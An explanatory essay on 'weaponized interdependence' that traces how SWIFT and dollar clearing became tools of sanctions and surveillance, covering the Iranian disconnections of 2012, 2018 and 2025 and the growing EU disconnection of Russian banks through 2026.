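# Weaponized interdependence: how shared financial and trade networks became tools of coercion, and whether AI chip keys would too

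## What is a chokepoint, and how do shared networks come to have one?

SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels, runs a network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. In March 2012 the European Union forbade it to serve a list of Iranian banks, including Iran's central bank, and SWIFT disconnected them. Even banks in countries that had imposed no sanctions could then no longer send payment instructions to the disconnected banks by the usual route.

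The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) named this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence*, and the Iranian disconnection is one of their main cases. Weaponized interdependence is a state's use of its authority over the central points of a shared network to coerce or watch others. The network may carry money, goods or information. Farrell and Newman stress that businesses mostly built these networks to cut costs or win markets, and that governments began using them for coercion later.

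The vocabulary comes from network theory. A network consists of nodes (banks, ports, computers) and the ties between them, and a node's degree is the number of ties it has. A hub is a node that handles an outsized share of the traffic. Authority over a hub can give a state the chokepoint effect, which is the power to deny others the use of the hub or penalise them for using it. It can also give the state the panopticon effect, which is the power to learn about others from their traffic and is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. A state can have one power without the other. It needs only the records to watch traffic, and it can collect them in secret, but to block traffic it must make the hub's operator turn customers away. The US government has read a great deal of the internet traffic that crosses American soil and has blocked very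 little of it.

Neither effect is new. Before the First World War, London was the centre of the world's trade, finance and insurance, and Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that international trade relied on. According to historians cited by Farrell and Newman, British planners used this position to track strategic goods and drew up extensive plans to use it to disrupt enemy economies. Germany tried to avoid depending on British cables by developing wireless.

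The phrase is now used much more broadly than it was in 2019. Krugman (2026), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, applied it to Iran's closing of the Strait of Hormuz, China's threats to cut off rare earths and American tariff threats against Canada. A tariff threat requires only a large customer, not a hub, so the narrower 2019 meaning is more useful for asking how a shared network becomes a tool of coercion.

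### Why networks grow a centre

The simplest reason shared networks develop a central point is that it costs less than linking every member directly. Ten banks that want to pay one another directly need 45 relationships, one for each pair, but only ten if they all connect to a common point. For 11,000 institutions, roughly the number on SWIFT in 2020, direct payment would take about 60 million relationships, compared with 11,000 through a common point. Each relationship takes money to set up and maintain, and a central operator can spread its fixed costs over more traffic as it grows.

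Growth then makes the network more unequal. Suppose bank A has a tie to each of banks B, C and D, which have no ties to one another. In the simplest model of what network theorists call preferential attachment, a newcomer picks a partner at random, with each bank's chance proportional to the number of ties it already has. The three ties have six ends, and A holds three of them, so the newcomer has a three in six chance of picking A and a one in six chance of picking B. If it picks A, A then holds four of eight ends. The next newcomer still has an even chance of picking A, but B's chance drops to one in eight. If the first ten newcomers all join A, A has 13 ties, every other bank has one, and B's chance of being picked next is one in 26.

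That unbroken run would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries, but banks do not choose partners at random. A newcomer that joins A can pay C through one intermediary, while one that joins B must go through both B and A. Intermediary banks charge for the service, so a newcomer that wants lower fees joins A, and so does the next one. Each arrival makes A more useful to later arrivals, which economists call a network effect. Once there are 14 banks, all 78 pairs that do not include A have to deal through it. Farrell and Newman add that a central node handles more information and more relationships than any other, and that others connect to it to get that information.

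The next step is lock-in. Suppose a new firm, Z, offers A's service at half the price. The first bank to leave A for Z could reach no other bank there, so no bank gains by moving alone, even though all 13 would gain by moving together. A challenger therefore needs both a better product and a way to get the banks to move together. Farrell and Newman give the example of Facebook, which kept its users despite rivals with better privacy because no user wanted to move to an empty site.

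The article relies on history to explain why so many hubs ended up in the same few countries. American and other Western firms led the relevant technologies when the latest wave of globalisation came, so the early, well-connected nodes were theirs, and the growth process favoured early nodes.

Payments data clearly show that traffic is concentrated in a few institutions. According to the Federal Reserve's *Fedwire Funds Transfer System* (2014), some 6,500 institutions could use Fedwire, the US central bank's system for large transfers, and ten of them accounted for about 60% of the value sent in 2013. CHIPS, the privately run counterpart, had 52 participating banks in 2011 and 42 in 2025, while its average daily traffic rose from $1.61 trillion to $2.01 trillion, according to The Clearing House's *CHIPS® Network Volume and Value Statistics*. The cause of this concentration is less clear.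 *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*, by the New York Fed economists Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada (2023), reports that the number of banks offering cross-border payment services to other banks fell by roughly 22% between 2011 and 2019, even as the value of cross-border payments grew. The paper attributes much of the decline to the cost of complying with rules against money laundering and terrorist finance, which made small or risky clients unprofitable. Models of preferential attachment do not account for this effect of regulation.

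Farrell and Newman offer the growth mechanisms only as plausible causes, call their case histories a "plausibility probe", and limit the claim of self-reinforcement to the short and medium term. They also exclude markets with no underlying network, such as oil, which has many sellers and buyers and trades freely enough that no single point controls it.

### What a state needs before it can use a hub

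The theory's first condition for coercion is authority over the hub, meaning legal jurisdiction or physical access. A state with the only hub on its territory can act alone. Where hubs lie in several jurisdictions, or one hub is exposed to several, the governments concerned have to act together or at least not obstruct each other. In 2019 Farrell and Newman wrote that only the United States, the European Union and, increasingly, China met this condition across important networks, while other states could disrupt those networks but not control them.

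The second condition is that a government has the institutions to exercise its authority. It needs a statute that lets it give the order, an agency that can identify targets and enforce compliance, and domestic norms that permit such orders. SWIFT, for example, has its headquarters in an EU member state and must obey EU law, yet Farrell and Newman find that the EU controlled SWIFT only when its members agreed unanimously on formal sanctions, with the United States prodding them. The EU had no equivalent of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs American sanctions. Norms can also constrain governments. European privacy law limits what data internet companies may collect and keep, which leaves European governments less data to examine.

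It follows from these two conditions that a state with jurisdiction and capable institutions should be able both to watch and to block. A state with jurisdiction but only partial institutions should be able to do one or the other, and a state without jurisdiction should be able to do neither, however rich it is.

The condition about institutions is the less binding of the two, because governments can build the institutions they lack. The United States gained some of its later reach from surveillance and financial laws it passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Farrell and Newman recognise that domestic institutions can change, but describe them as sticky, because citizens and firms fear that a government will use a new power on them as well as on foreigners. Missing institutions can therefore explain why a state has not yet used a hub, but they are weaker grounds for predicting that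 it never will.

### How this differs from having a big market or a captive customer

States have long been able to put pressure on each other by threatening to close a large market or to stop selling a good the other country cannot get elsewhere. Farrell and Newman argue that authority over a hub differs from both kinds of power because it reaches dealings between other parties. If the United States closes its own market to an Iranian exporter, the exporter can try India. But if the exporter's bank cannot receive payment instructions from anyone, the Indian buyer will have trouble paying, even though India has imposed no restrictions.

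Past sanctions show the difference. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the United States embargoed exports to it, froze its assets under American jurisdiction and made financial dealings with it illegal. As Cipriani and colleagues observe, those measures bound US residents but did not cut off North Korea's access to international payment systems. Western measures against South Africa in the 1980s were of the same type but narrower. They fell mainly on new investment, and Britain and Germany, the two largest investors, declined to make them binding. One estimate put the annual cost to South Africa at less than 0.25% of its national product. The usual weakness of a market sanction is that it works only as far as the coalition extends, and the target looks for partners outside it. Farrell and Newman argue that if the United States and the EU had been able to close only their own markets,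 Iran could readily have turned to other financial partners.

Sanctions in general have become more common. Using an international sanctions database, Cipriani and colleagues count 52 new episodes in the 1950s and 257 in the 2010s, and the share that combined trade and financial measures rose from 12% to 42%. Cutting a target off from payment infrastructure is a recent form of sanction.

The article also argues against the leading liberal account of globalisation, which for decades held that dense economic ties make coercion harder. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who developed the idea of "complex interdependence", described a world of many actors and many issues, in which force was of little use and dependence ran in both directions. They held that a country which relies on one supplier and has no substitute is vulnerable, and they conceded that the United States looks, to a first approximation,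 like the hub of global networks. But they thought it a mistake to picture an American hub with dependent spokes, because different networks have different hubs and lopsidedness should shrink over time as others fill the gaps. In the toy network above, B and C already have a reason to connect directly, and a stronger one if A starts to bully them. Nye added that states entangled with each other hesitate to attack because they would also harm themselves. Anne-Marie Slaughter went further and pictured the world as a web rather than a chessboard, with so many paths between any two points that influence comes from working with others ("power with") rather than dominating them ("power over").

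The two camps disagree mostly about whether lopsided networks even out. Farrell and Newman argue that the important ones have become more centralised as they grew, and the history of bank messaging supports them, where SWIFT went from about 500 user firms in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions by 2016. The camps disagree much less about the long run. In the same article, Farrell and Newman warn that coercion gives targets, and even allies, a reason to leave, and that states stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The gaps in these networks could therefore still fill, as Keohane and Nye expect, but late and because of the coercion.

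### One dollar payment, step by step

These ideas have been applied most to money, and a payment involves several operations that different organisations perform in different countries. Suppose a firm in Istanbul owes a supplier in Busan $1 million for machine parts. Neither company is American, and the parts never pass through the United States. They priced the deal in dollars because most trade is done that way. Cipriani and colleagues report that at the end of 2020 the dollar made up 86% of the value of trade-finance traffic on SWIFT, against 7% for the euro.

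The firm's bank in Istanbul cannot send dollars directly to Korea. Few central banks admit a foreign bank with no local presence to their payment systems, and the Federal Reserve admits foreign banks to Fedwire only through branches, agencies or affiliates in the United States. So the Istanbul bank keeps dollars at a bank in New York in a correspondent account, which is an account one bank holds at another to pay in a currency or country where it has no direct access. Bankers call the Istanbul bank's record of that money the nostro account (Italian for "ours") and the New York bank's record the vostro ("yours"). Suppose the Istanbul bank has $20 million in this account, and the supplier's Korean bank has $8 million with a different correspondent. The payment then runs as follows.

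1. The Istanbul firm tells its bank to pay, and the bank takes $1 million from the firm's account.
2. The Istanbul bank sends a SWIFT message to its New York correspondent with the amount, the payer and the payee. This is messaging, and no money has moved between banks. SWIFT holds no funds and keeps no accounts for its users.
3. The New York correspondent checks the instruction, including against sanctions rules, and reduces the Istanbul bank's balance from $20 million to $19 million.
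4. The correspondent passes $1 million to the Korean bank's correspondent through CHIPS or Fedwire. This is clearing (working out who owes what) and settlement (moving the money).
5. The Korean bank's correspondent raises that bank's balance from $8 million to $9 million and notifies it, again usually over SWIFT. The Korean bank credits the supplier.

The dollars have gone from one New York account to another. If both foreign banks had used the same correspondent, that bank would have skipped step 4 and made two entries in its own books, but the entries would still have been in New York.

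Step 4 can go through either Fedwire or CHIPS. Fedwire settles each payment separately and in full by moving balances between accounts that banks hold at the Federal Reserve, and each transfer is final immediately. It settled more than $4.7 trillion a day on average in mid-2025, according to a release on Business Wire. CHIPS needs less cash because it offsets payments against each other. If one bank owes another $100 million and is owed $92 million in return, a transfer of $8 million settles all $192 million. The Clearing House's *CHIPS®* reports that, in practice, each dollar of funding settles about $26 of payments. CHIPS both clears payments and settles them with finality throughout the day, according to The Clearing House, although people often say that CHIPS clears and Fedwire settles. Other large payment and settlement systems also rely on Fedwire for funding.

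CHIPS mainly handles payments like the one from Istanbul. About 95% of its payments are the dollar side of a transfer that starts or ends abroad, according to The Clearing House's *CHIPS® Network Successfully Migrates to ISO 20022 Message Format* (2024). The Federal Reserve (2025) also says that Fedwire and CHIPS support the dollar side of many cross-border transactions. The major hubs for settling dollars are in New York, though Hong Kong also runs a system that handles US dollar payments.

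If the Istanbul bank instead loses only its SWIFT connection, its money still sits in New York, and its correspondent may still lawfully act on its instructions. But the bank has lost the quick, standard way to send them. It can telephone, write, or use another messaging network, and because SWIFT's message standards are public, a substitute can copy the format. Still, the inconvenience is severe. Cipriani and colleagues recount that when banks used telex, the teleprinter network that preceded SWIFT, a single cross-border transaction often took more than ten messages and laborious checks that the sender was genuine. The loss also affects every currency, because the bank sent its euro and yen instructions over the same connection.

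If the bank instead gets its SWIFT connection back but loses its dollar accounts, its messages will arrive, but no correspondent bank in New York will act on them. If OFAC has ordered a block, the correspondent must take in the funds and freeze them. This is worse than a refusal because the owner can neither complete the payment nor get the money back until OFAC acts. The bank can still pay in euros, but it can pay a supplier who insists on dollars only if another bank with a New York account is willing to make the payment for it and share the risk.

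Losing access to SWIFT makes payment slow and awkward in all currencies, while losing access to dollar clearing makes it nearly impossible in the most important one. SWIFT is subject to Belgian and EU law, and CHIPS, Fedwire and the New York correspondents are subject to American law, although Washington has found ways to put pressure on SWIFT as well. Both are also useful for surveillance, because SWIFT messages include the names of the parties and the sum, and American banks generally have to collect information on who sends and receives the payments they handle.

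Primary sanctions bind persons and transactions within the sanctioning state's jurisdiction. If the supplier in the example were a blocked Iranian company, a primary sanction would require the New York correspondent to stop the payment at step 3, even if Turkish law allowed it. Secondary sanctions threaten outsiders who deal with the target. If the Istanbul bank paid the Iranian company in Turkish lira, with no American bank involved, Washington could still threaten to cut off the Istanbul bank's New York account. When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, many of the penalties it restored applied to foreign firms even if they had no presence in America. The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

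Secondary sanctions make network power harder to distinguish from ordinary market power. Threatening the Istanbul bank with the loss of its access to the United States is much like the old threat to close a market. But the bank uses its New York account to pay the supplier in Busan, and most of its other customers' suppliers too, so it has to take the warning seriously even if it does hardly any business with Americans.

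## How was SWIFT turned against Iran?

The United States controls access to New York accounts under its own law, but SWIFT is a Belgian company owned by its users. In 1992 it could still refuse government requests to see its records. By 2018 it was cutting off Iranian banks that European law allowed it to serve. SWIFT lost the power to refuse in stages, and in most of those stages some other body could still have stopped the process.

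### A network built to avoid depending on a rival

In the early 1970s the few banks with much business abroad still sent payment instructions by telegram and telex. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, built a replacement called MARTI (Machine Readable Telegraphic Input) and hoped to sell it to the others. According to Farrell and Newman, European banks and First National City's American competitors worried about becoming dependent on it. They could turn MARTI down because no bank yet needed it to reach the rest. A small group of these banks founded SWIFT in 1973 and placed its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. SWIFT carried its first message in 1977.

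SWIFT's founders worried that a competitor could control the hub, so they shared ownership of it. Shared ownership protects the members from one another, but not from a government with jurisdiction over the company.

The cooperative, which now writes its name Swift, still has that structure. Some 2,400 shareholding institutions elect a board of 25 directors. The central banks of the G-10 (actually eleven rich countries, including the United States) oversee it with the European Central Bank, and the National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight. A wider forum, set up in 2012, also includes the central banks of China, India, Russia and other countries. The overseers mainly check that the network is secure and resilient, and they do not decide whom it serves.

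SWIFT describes itself as neutral. It says that it does not monitor or control what its users send, that the banks handling a payment must judge whether it is lawful, and that only governments can decide on sanctions. It promises to obey the sanctions laws that apply to it, and because it is incorporated in Belgium, it treats EU law as the law it must follow.

Governments first tested this position in 1992, when the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, asked for access to SWIFT's records to trace illicit money. SWIFT refused, arguing that it carried messages as a telephone company carries calls, and that the authorities should ask the banks instead. The FATF had no power to compel a company to hand over data, so the request went no further. Lenny Schrank, a former head of SWIFT, later recalled that the request first made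 the company "think the unthinkable", that governments would want its data, though he added that nobody was thinking about terrorism then.

At that time SWIFT could also still choose its customers. It turned down La Poste, the French postal operator, which wanted to use the network for its banking business, saying it was not a traditional bank. The European Commission took up the case under competition law and found that SWIFT held a monopoly in international payment messages. The Commission suspended its action in October 1997 after SWIFT agreed to change its membership rules. From then on SWIFT had to operate much like a public utility, open to any institution that met its criteria, and by about 2000 nearly all the world's major financial institutions used it.

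The Commission was protecting institutions that SWIFT had shut out, such as La Poste. But open access also removed their reason to build or join another network, so a bank that later lost its connection to SWIFT had fewer alternatives.

### How the US Treasury came to read the messages

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury looked for ways to follow terrorists' money and concluded that it could lawfully subpoena SWIFT. It called the effort the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. SWIFT kept all its relevant messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in Virginia, so that either could take over if the other failed. The Virginia server put a full copy within reach of American law, including messages about payments that never touched the United States. SWIFT had refused the FATF, but it could not ignore a subpoena in the same way.

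European legislators could not object either, because the programme was secret. The *New York Times* revealed it in June 2006, which angered European officials (Associated Press, 2010). In 2006 and 2007 SWIFT also changed its payment formats to carry more detail about the customer ordering a payment, because new FATF standards required banks to send it. In 2010 it made a similar change to the messages banks use to fund each other's customer payments.

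Europe gained a say when SWIFT changed where it stored its data. On 1 January 2010 SWIFT split its system into an American zone and a European zone, and a subpoena in Virginia could not reach messages stored only in Europe. The Treasury now needed an agreement with the EU, and the European Parliament rejected the first version over weak protections for civil liberties. Washington sent senior officials to argue for the programme, including Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner. The Parliament consented to a revised agreement on 8 July 2010, and it took effect on 1 August.

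The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) describes how the revised system works. The Treasury drafts a request, usually monthly, naming the message types and regions it wants. The director of OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, gives final approval. Europol, the EU's police agency, receives a copy, and SWIFT must deliver the data once Europol confirms that the request is as narrow as possible. Treasury analysts may search the data only for a person or group with a stated link to terrorism, and the agreement forbids data mining and automated profiling, according to a European Parliament summary. Overseers appointed by SWIFT and by the Commission can watch searches as they happen and block them. The Treasury must delete the data after five years, and the programme excludes payments within the single euro payments area.

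On paper, Europol can refuse a request and an overseer can refuse a search. In the three years to November 2021, the period the Commission's review covers, Europol handled 33 requests in an average of two days each and never needed to ask for further information. The overseers checked all 29,807 searches, questioned 697 and blocked 114, about one in 260, as too broad. So few refusals could mean that the analysts were careful or that the overseers were lenient. The European review team examined a sample of 20 searches and found no breach, which is reassuring, but the sample is small for judging nearly 30,000. The Treasury does not publish how many messages it receives, arguing that the volumes would help terrorists avoid the message types and regions it collects.

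European governments have also come to rely on the programme. In the first six months, they and EU bodies asked the Treasury for 15 searches. In the 36 months covered by the 2022 review, they asked for 508, nearly six times as many per month. About 200 of those returned nothing, but the rest helped to produce more than 47,000 leads. Nearly half the leads from all searches went to Europol, so the agency that checks the American requests for data is also one of the main users of the results. The Commission recognised this tension and asked Europol to keep its checking separate from its intelligence work with the Americans. Farrell and Newman conclude that, despite the public protests, the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved of the surveillance as long as Washington shared what it found.

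The agreement lets the Treasury use the data only against terrorism and its financing, not to police Iran's nuclear trade. The campaign to disconnect Iran from SWIFT needed a different legal power.

### The disconnection of March 2012

That campaign began with United Against Nuclear Iran, a private group set up by Richard Holbrooke, Dennis Ross and other prominent American policymakers, which pressed companies and governments to isolate Tehran. The group drew on SWIFT's own annual review for 2010, which reported that 19 Iranian banks and 25 other institutions in the country used the network. On 30 January 2012, the group wrote to SWIFT that Iran was using the system to finance its nuclear programme, terrorism and domestic repression.

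SWIFT could have ignored the pressure group's letter. But three days later, on 2 February, the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have let the US government impose sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian institutions. The language was not yet law, and SWIFT could have waited to see whether Congress would pass it. But SWIFT had a lot to lose, because it had a data centre in Virginia and most of the large American banks used its network.

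Six weeks later, on 15 March, the EU's member governments adopted Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP, which banned the supply of "specialised financial messaging services" to every Iranian person and entity already subject to an EU asset freeze. *EU expands sanctions against Iran* (2012), by the law firm White & Case, lists Bank Melli, Bank Tejarat and the central bank among those affected. EU sanctions require unanimity, so any one member state could have blocked the decision. A refusal would have counted most at this point, but no member state refused.

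SWIFT announced the same day that it would comply. Swift (2012) called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented" and said the Belgian Treasury had confirmed that the decision bound the company. It disconnected the banks on Saturday 17 March at 16.00 GMT. SWIFT now cites Regulation 267/2012 as its legal ground, but the EU adopted that regulation on 23 March, six days after the disconnection. Under EU law, a regulation binds companies directly, while a foreign policy decision of the Council is addressed to the member states. SWIFT therefore acted on the decision and the Belgian Treasury's reading of it, without waiting for a regulation.

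In its statement, SWIFT did not say how many banks the ban covered, but the *New York Times* put the number at as many as 30. The ban applied only to banks on the EU's list, so an Iranian bank that the EU had not listed could stay connected.

Farrell and Newman doubt that the EU would have acted without American pressure, but their view is hard to prove. European governments had their own fears about Iran's nuclear programme and were already tightening sanctions that winter, so the Senate's threat may have hastened a decision some of them wanted anyway. Farrell and Newman also think Washington might have struggled to act alone against a united Europe.

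### How much of the damage came from SWIFT?

A European official told reporters that the cut-off could "seriously cripple" Iranian banking, and White & Case expected it to disrupt payments with Iranian companies worldwide. These forecasts are hard to check because other measures against Iran came within months of the disconnection. The EU had agreed in January 2012 to stop buying Iranian oil, and new American legislation threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank.

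The rest of the EU's own package also made payments harder. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 267/2012* (2012) forbade European banks to open new accounts or correspondent relationships with banks based in Iran. Transfers to or from any Iranian person above €10,000 required advance notice to the authorities, and most transfers of €40,000 or more required permission. Payments for food, medicine and humanitarian purposes needed only the notice. Permission was supposed to be the normal outcome, since officials had to grant it unless they had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and silence for four weeks counted as consent. But an exporter waiting four weeks for an answer would have felt the delay whether or not the Iranian bank still had its SWIFT connection. (The same article exempts firms that only supply banks with messaging systems from these duties, which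 fits SWIFT's description of itself as a carrier.)

But the oil embargo and the disconnection affected different buyers. The embargo stopped Italian refineries from buying Iranian crude, so they had no payments for the disconnection to block. Indian refineries could still buy, but they needed another way to pay if the seller's bank was on the EU's list. The delays, discounts and fees in sales to buyers like these are the closest measure of the disconnection's effect. Total Iranian oil exports, the figure most often quoted, combine the effects of both measures. Even the Indian trade is an imperfect guide, because the United States was pressing Asian buyers and their banks at the same time.

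There is better evidence of how much Iran wanted the connection back than of how much losing it hurt. Farrell and Newman describe the SWIFT ban as a top priority for Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, in the nuclear talks. But the remark they quote from him, that the deal would be "made or broken" over sanctions, is about American sanctions in general and does not mention SWIFT. The nuclear agreement itself is stronger evidence. Signed off on 14 July 2015 by Iran, the EU and six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action specifically required the EU to lift its restrictions on financial messaging.

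### Reconnection in 2016

In October 2015, the EU adopted the legislation needed for Iranian banks to return to SWIFT, but suspended its effect until the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had verified that Iran had carried out its side of the nuclear deal. The inspectors could therefore delay the banks' return, as any EU government could have before October, but SWIFT could not speed it up. When the legislation took effect in January 2016, Swift (2016) announced that banks taken off the EU's list could reconnect automatically once they had passed its normal administrative and technical checks, while those still on the list stayed cut off.

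The head of Iran's chamber of commerce expected Iranian banks to return to SWIFT by the end of January, MEED's *Iranian banks to return to Swift* (2016) reported, but it took a little longer. Euromoney's *Banks frustrated as Iran's Swift return is held up* described early problems and named the Chinese bank ICBC as the front-runner among interested foreign banks. According to MEED's *Iranian banks reconnect to Swift* (2016), Iran's central bank had said by 18 February that it and all the other non-sanctioned banks had reconnected, although some of their foreign branches were still waiting. The central bank had been off the network for almost four years.

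Reconnecting Iranian banks to SWIFT restored only their ability to exchange payment messages. The EU could not change the American law that still kept Iranian payments out of dollar clearing, or remove foreign banks' fear of losing their New York accounts if they handled Iranian business in other currencies.

### The suspension of November 2018

When the United States left the nuclear agreement in May 2018, it again threatened measures over SWIFT's service to Iran. The EU opposed these measures. It had not put Iran's banks back on its sanctions list, so no European law required SWIFT to disconnect them. SWIFT still suspended several of the banks on 5 November, the day American sanctions on them returned.

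In a short statement quoted in AFP's *US sanctions* (2018), SWIFT called the suspension regrettable but said it had acted to protect the "stability and integrity" of the world's financial system. The statement did not mention the sanctions that had returned that day, as Reuters noted in a report carried in Gulf News' *SWIFT says decision ‘in the interest of stability’*. SWIFT also did not say at first which banks it had suspended. It now adds that it acted on "an assessment of the economic situation" and calls the suspension an isolated event.

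Farrell and Newman argue instead that SWIFT cut the banks off because of the threat of American sanctions, and that financial stability was its public explanation. The timing strongly supports them. SWIFT has pointed to no development in Iranian banking that could have endangered the world's finances in the first week of November, and the one large change that week was in American policy.

SWIFT may still have been sincere in citing the stability of the system, if the danger it had in mind was the threat of American sanctions. Sanctions on SWIFT or on the banks represented on its board could have disrupted messaging for every institution on the network, and the board might well have decided that this risk outweighed the business of a few Iranian banks. SWIFT also had a legal reason to leave the threat out of its statement, because an EU blocking statute forbade European companies to comply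 with these particular American sanctions on Iran.

The episode casts doubt on SWIFT's claim to neutrality. SWIFT says that it cannot choose which jurisdiction's sanctions to follow and must comply with EU rules, but also that it may restrict access in exceptional circumstances to protect the financial system. The second rule gives SWIFT discretion that the first appears to deny it. In 2018 it used that discretion to produce the result that American policy sought and European policy opposed.

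The events of 2018 also cast doubt on Farrell and Newman's argument that, in 2012, the United States would have had difficulty acting alone against concerted European opposition. Europe objected in 2018, yet the United States got most of what it wanted without a European order. The EU had the legal power to make SWIFT drop a bank, but making it keep one was much harder because the company stood to lose far more by defying the United States than by disappointing the EU. The decision was formally SWIFT's, and it could have refused and risked the Treasury carrying out its threat. But a single American subpoena or sanction could reach SWIFT's operations and its largest users, and the EU had no comparable protection to offer.

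Many Iranian banks stayed off the network for years afterwards. *Iran, Russia Link Banking Systems Amid Western Sanctions*, a Reuters report carried by The Algemeiner in January 2023, described Iran as disconnected since the American sanctions of 2018 and said that Tehran and Moscow had just linked their own interbank messaging systems. But trade with Europe continued. *The EU reimposes nuclear related sanctions on Iran*, by the law firm Steptoe, cites official figures of €4.5 billion for EU-Iran trade in goods in 2024, most of it European exports of machinery, chemicals and instruments. SWIFT had suspended only some Iranian banks, and those exports show that buyers in Iran could still pay somehow.

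### The return of European sanctions in 2025

The nuclear agreement contained a "snapback" procedure for restoring UN sanctions if a party judged that Iran had broken its commitments. Once a party complained, the old sanctions would return unless the UN Security Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure on 28 August 2025. Weeks of negotiation failed to produce an extension, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

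Baker McKenzie's *Sanctions on Iran reinstated following triggering of JCPOA snapback by E3* explains that the EU then restored its own measures, which went further than the UN listings required. On 29 September it relisted more than 200 people and entities, including the Central Bank of Iran and several other major Iranian banks. European companies are again barred from supplying financial messaging services to anyone on the list. European banks may not open accounts for banks based in Iran, whether or not those banks are listed, and may not exchange transfers with them except in limited cases.

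This settled the legal question left open in 2018. SWIFT must now refuse the listed banks under the law of its home jurisdiction, as it had to between 2012 and 2016. The practical effect was probably smaller than in 2012, because many of the banks had already lost their access in 2018. It is unclear how many working connections ended in the autumn of 2025. SWIFT's public account of its disconnections includes the Russian banks it dropped in July 2025 but no new disconnections of Iranian banks after September.

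The US has since moved toward lifting its sanctions. On 17 June 2026, in an effort to end the war with Iran, President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that calls for all US sanctions to be removed on an agreed schedule. It also directs the Treasury to issue 60-day waivers while the two sides negotiate the details. Lawyers quoted in PYMNTS's *Banks Face Compliance-Related Headaches From Iran Deal* (2026) expected banks to hold back. Adam Smith, a former OFAC adviser, thought single deals that closed within the 60 days could work, but that banks willing to process them might be hard to find.

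A memorandum between Washington and Tehran cannot reconnect an Iranian bank to SWIFT while the bank is on the EU's sanctions list. In 2018 European law allowed SWIFT to serve Iranian banks, but American pressure stopped it. Now, even if the United States lifted all its sanctions, the EU's member governments would still have to agree to lift the EU's. Iran has had little relief from either side so far. In a television interview on 19 August, the governor of its central bank, Abdolnaser Hemmati, said that oil exports had fallen to zero and that the funds promised under the ceasefire had not arrived, according to Central Banking's *Iran’s central bank chief says its oil exports are at zero*.

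## What did disconnecting Russian banks from SWIFT achieve?

European politicians first debated cutting Russia off from SWIFT in 2014, two years after the EU had cut off Iran. Russia had annexed Crimea and was backing an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. On 18 September, the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the EU to consider the cutoff. But only the member governments could order it, and they left Russia's banks connected.

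Energy is the most likely reason the EU did not disconnect Russian banks in 2014. European companies bought much of their gas and oil from Russia and paid for it through the big state-controlled banks. When the EU disconnected Iran's banks, it had already agreed to stop buying Iranian oil, so it had few payments left to make there. It had no such plan for Russian gas in 2014. Governments also had to consider retaliation. In January 2015 the Russian prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, said that Russia would not limit its response to a disconnection.

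The governments had already chosen a milder measure. On 31 July 2014 they barred five state-controlled banks, including Sberbank, VTB and Gazprombank, from raising money on European capital markets. The banks could still make and receive payments, but European counterparties dealt with them much less. *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data* (Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2024) estimates that euro payments into the sanctioned banks' accounts fell by 59% and payments out of them by 50%, compared with other Russian banks.

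### The banks on the first list, and the banks left off it

Five days after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the EU's member governments amended Regulation 833/2014, the law they had used to impose economic sanctions on Russia since the Crimean crisis. The new Article 5h prohibits anyone under EU jurisdiction from providing specialised financial messaging services to banks listed in an annex. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022) listed seven: Bank Otkritie, Novikombank, Promsvyazbank, Bank Rossiya, Sovcombank, VEB and VTB. The ban took effect on 12 March and also covered Russian companies majority-owned by these banks. The EU had consulted Britain, the United States and Canada, according to the Shipowners' Club's *Russian Banks Banned from SWIFT*. TASS's *EU cuts seven Russian banks from SWIFT* (2022) reported that the Commission said it was ready to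 add more banks.

The order in which Russian banks lost access to SWIFT followed Europe's need to pay for energy through them. The governments at first left out Sberbank, which held about a third of the Russian banking system's assets, and Gazprombank. European buyers paid for much of their Russian energy through these two banks. The EU added Sberbank on 3 June 2022, together with Credit Bank of Moscow and the agricultural lender Rosselkhozbank, and SWIFT had to drop all three by 14 June. The regulation that added them also set the dates on which Europe would stop importing most Russian crude oil. Gazprombank, which handled the gas payments, was still connected in March 2023.

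Belarus, which had let Russian troops attack from its territory, came under a similar ban. From 20 March 2022, the ban covered Belagroprombank, Bank Dabrabyt and the Development Bank of the Republic of Belarus, according to mBank's *Sanctions on banks*.

A messaging ban alone still allows many transactions. The European Commission's *Specialised financial messaging services* (2023) advised that European companies could still deal with a disconnected bank, provided its assets were not frozen, and confirm payment orders by paper, fax or email. European banks could therefore keep sending payments to Rosselkhozbank, whose assets the EU had not frozen. Messaging companies, however, could not build workarounds that only appeared lawful.

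### From ten banks to more than a hundred

The EU disconnected no more Russian banks from SWIFT for 33 months after June 2022. Modern Diplomacy's *EU Unveils 21st Sanctions Package on Russia, Targets Banks* (2026) describes how Russian companies meanwhile moved their business to smaller lenders that were still connected. When the EU resumed disconnecting banks, it targeted those lenders.

| Date | Russian banks added | Running total |
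|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 7 | 7 |
| June 2022 | 3 | 10 |
| March 2025 | 13 | 23 |
| July 2025 | 22 | 45 |
| October 2025 | 5 | 50 |
| April 2026 | 20 | 70 |
| July 2026 | 33 | 103 |

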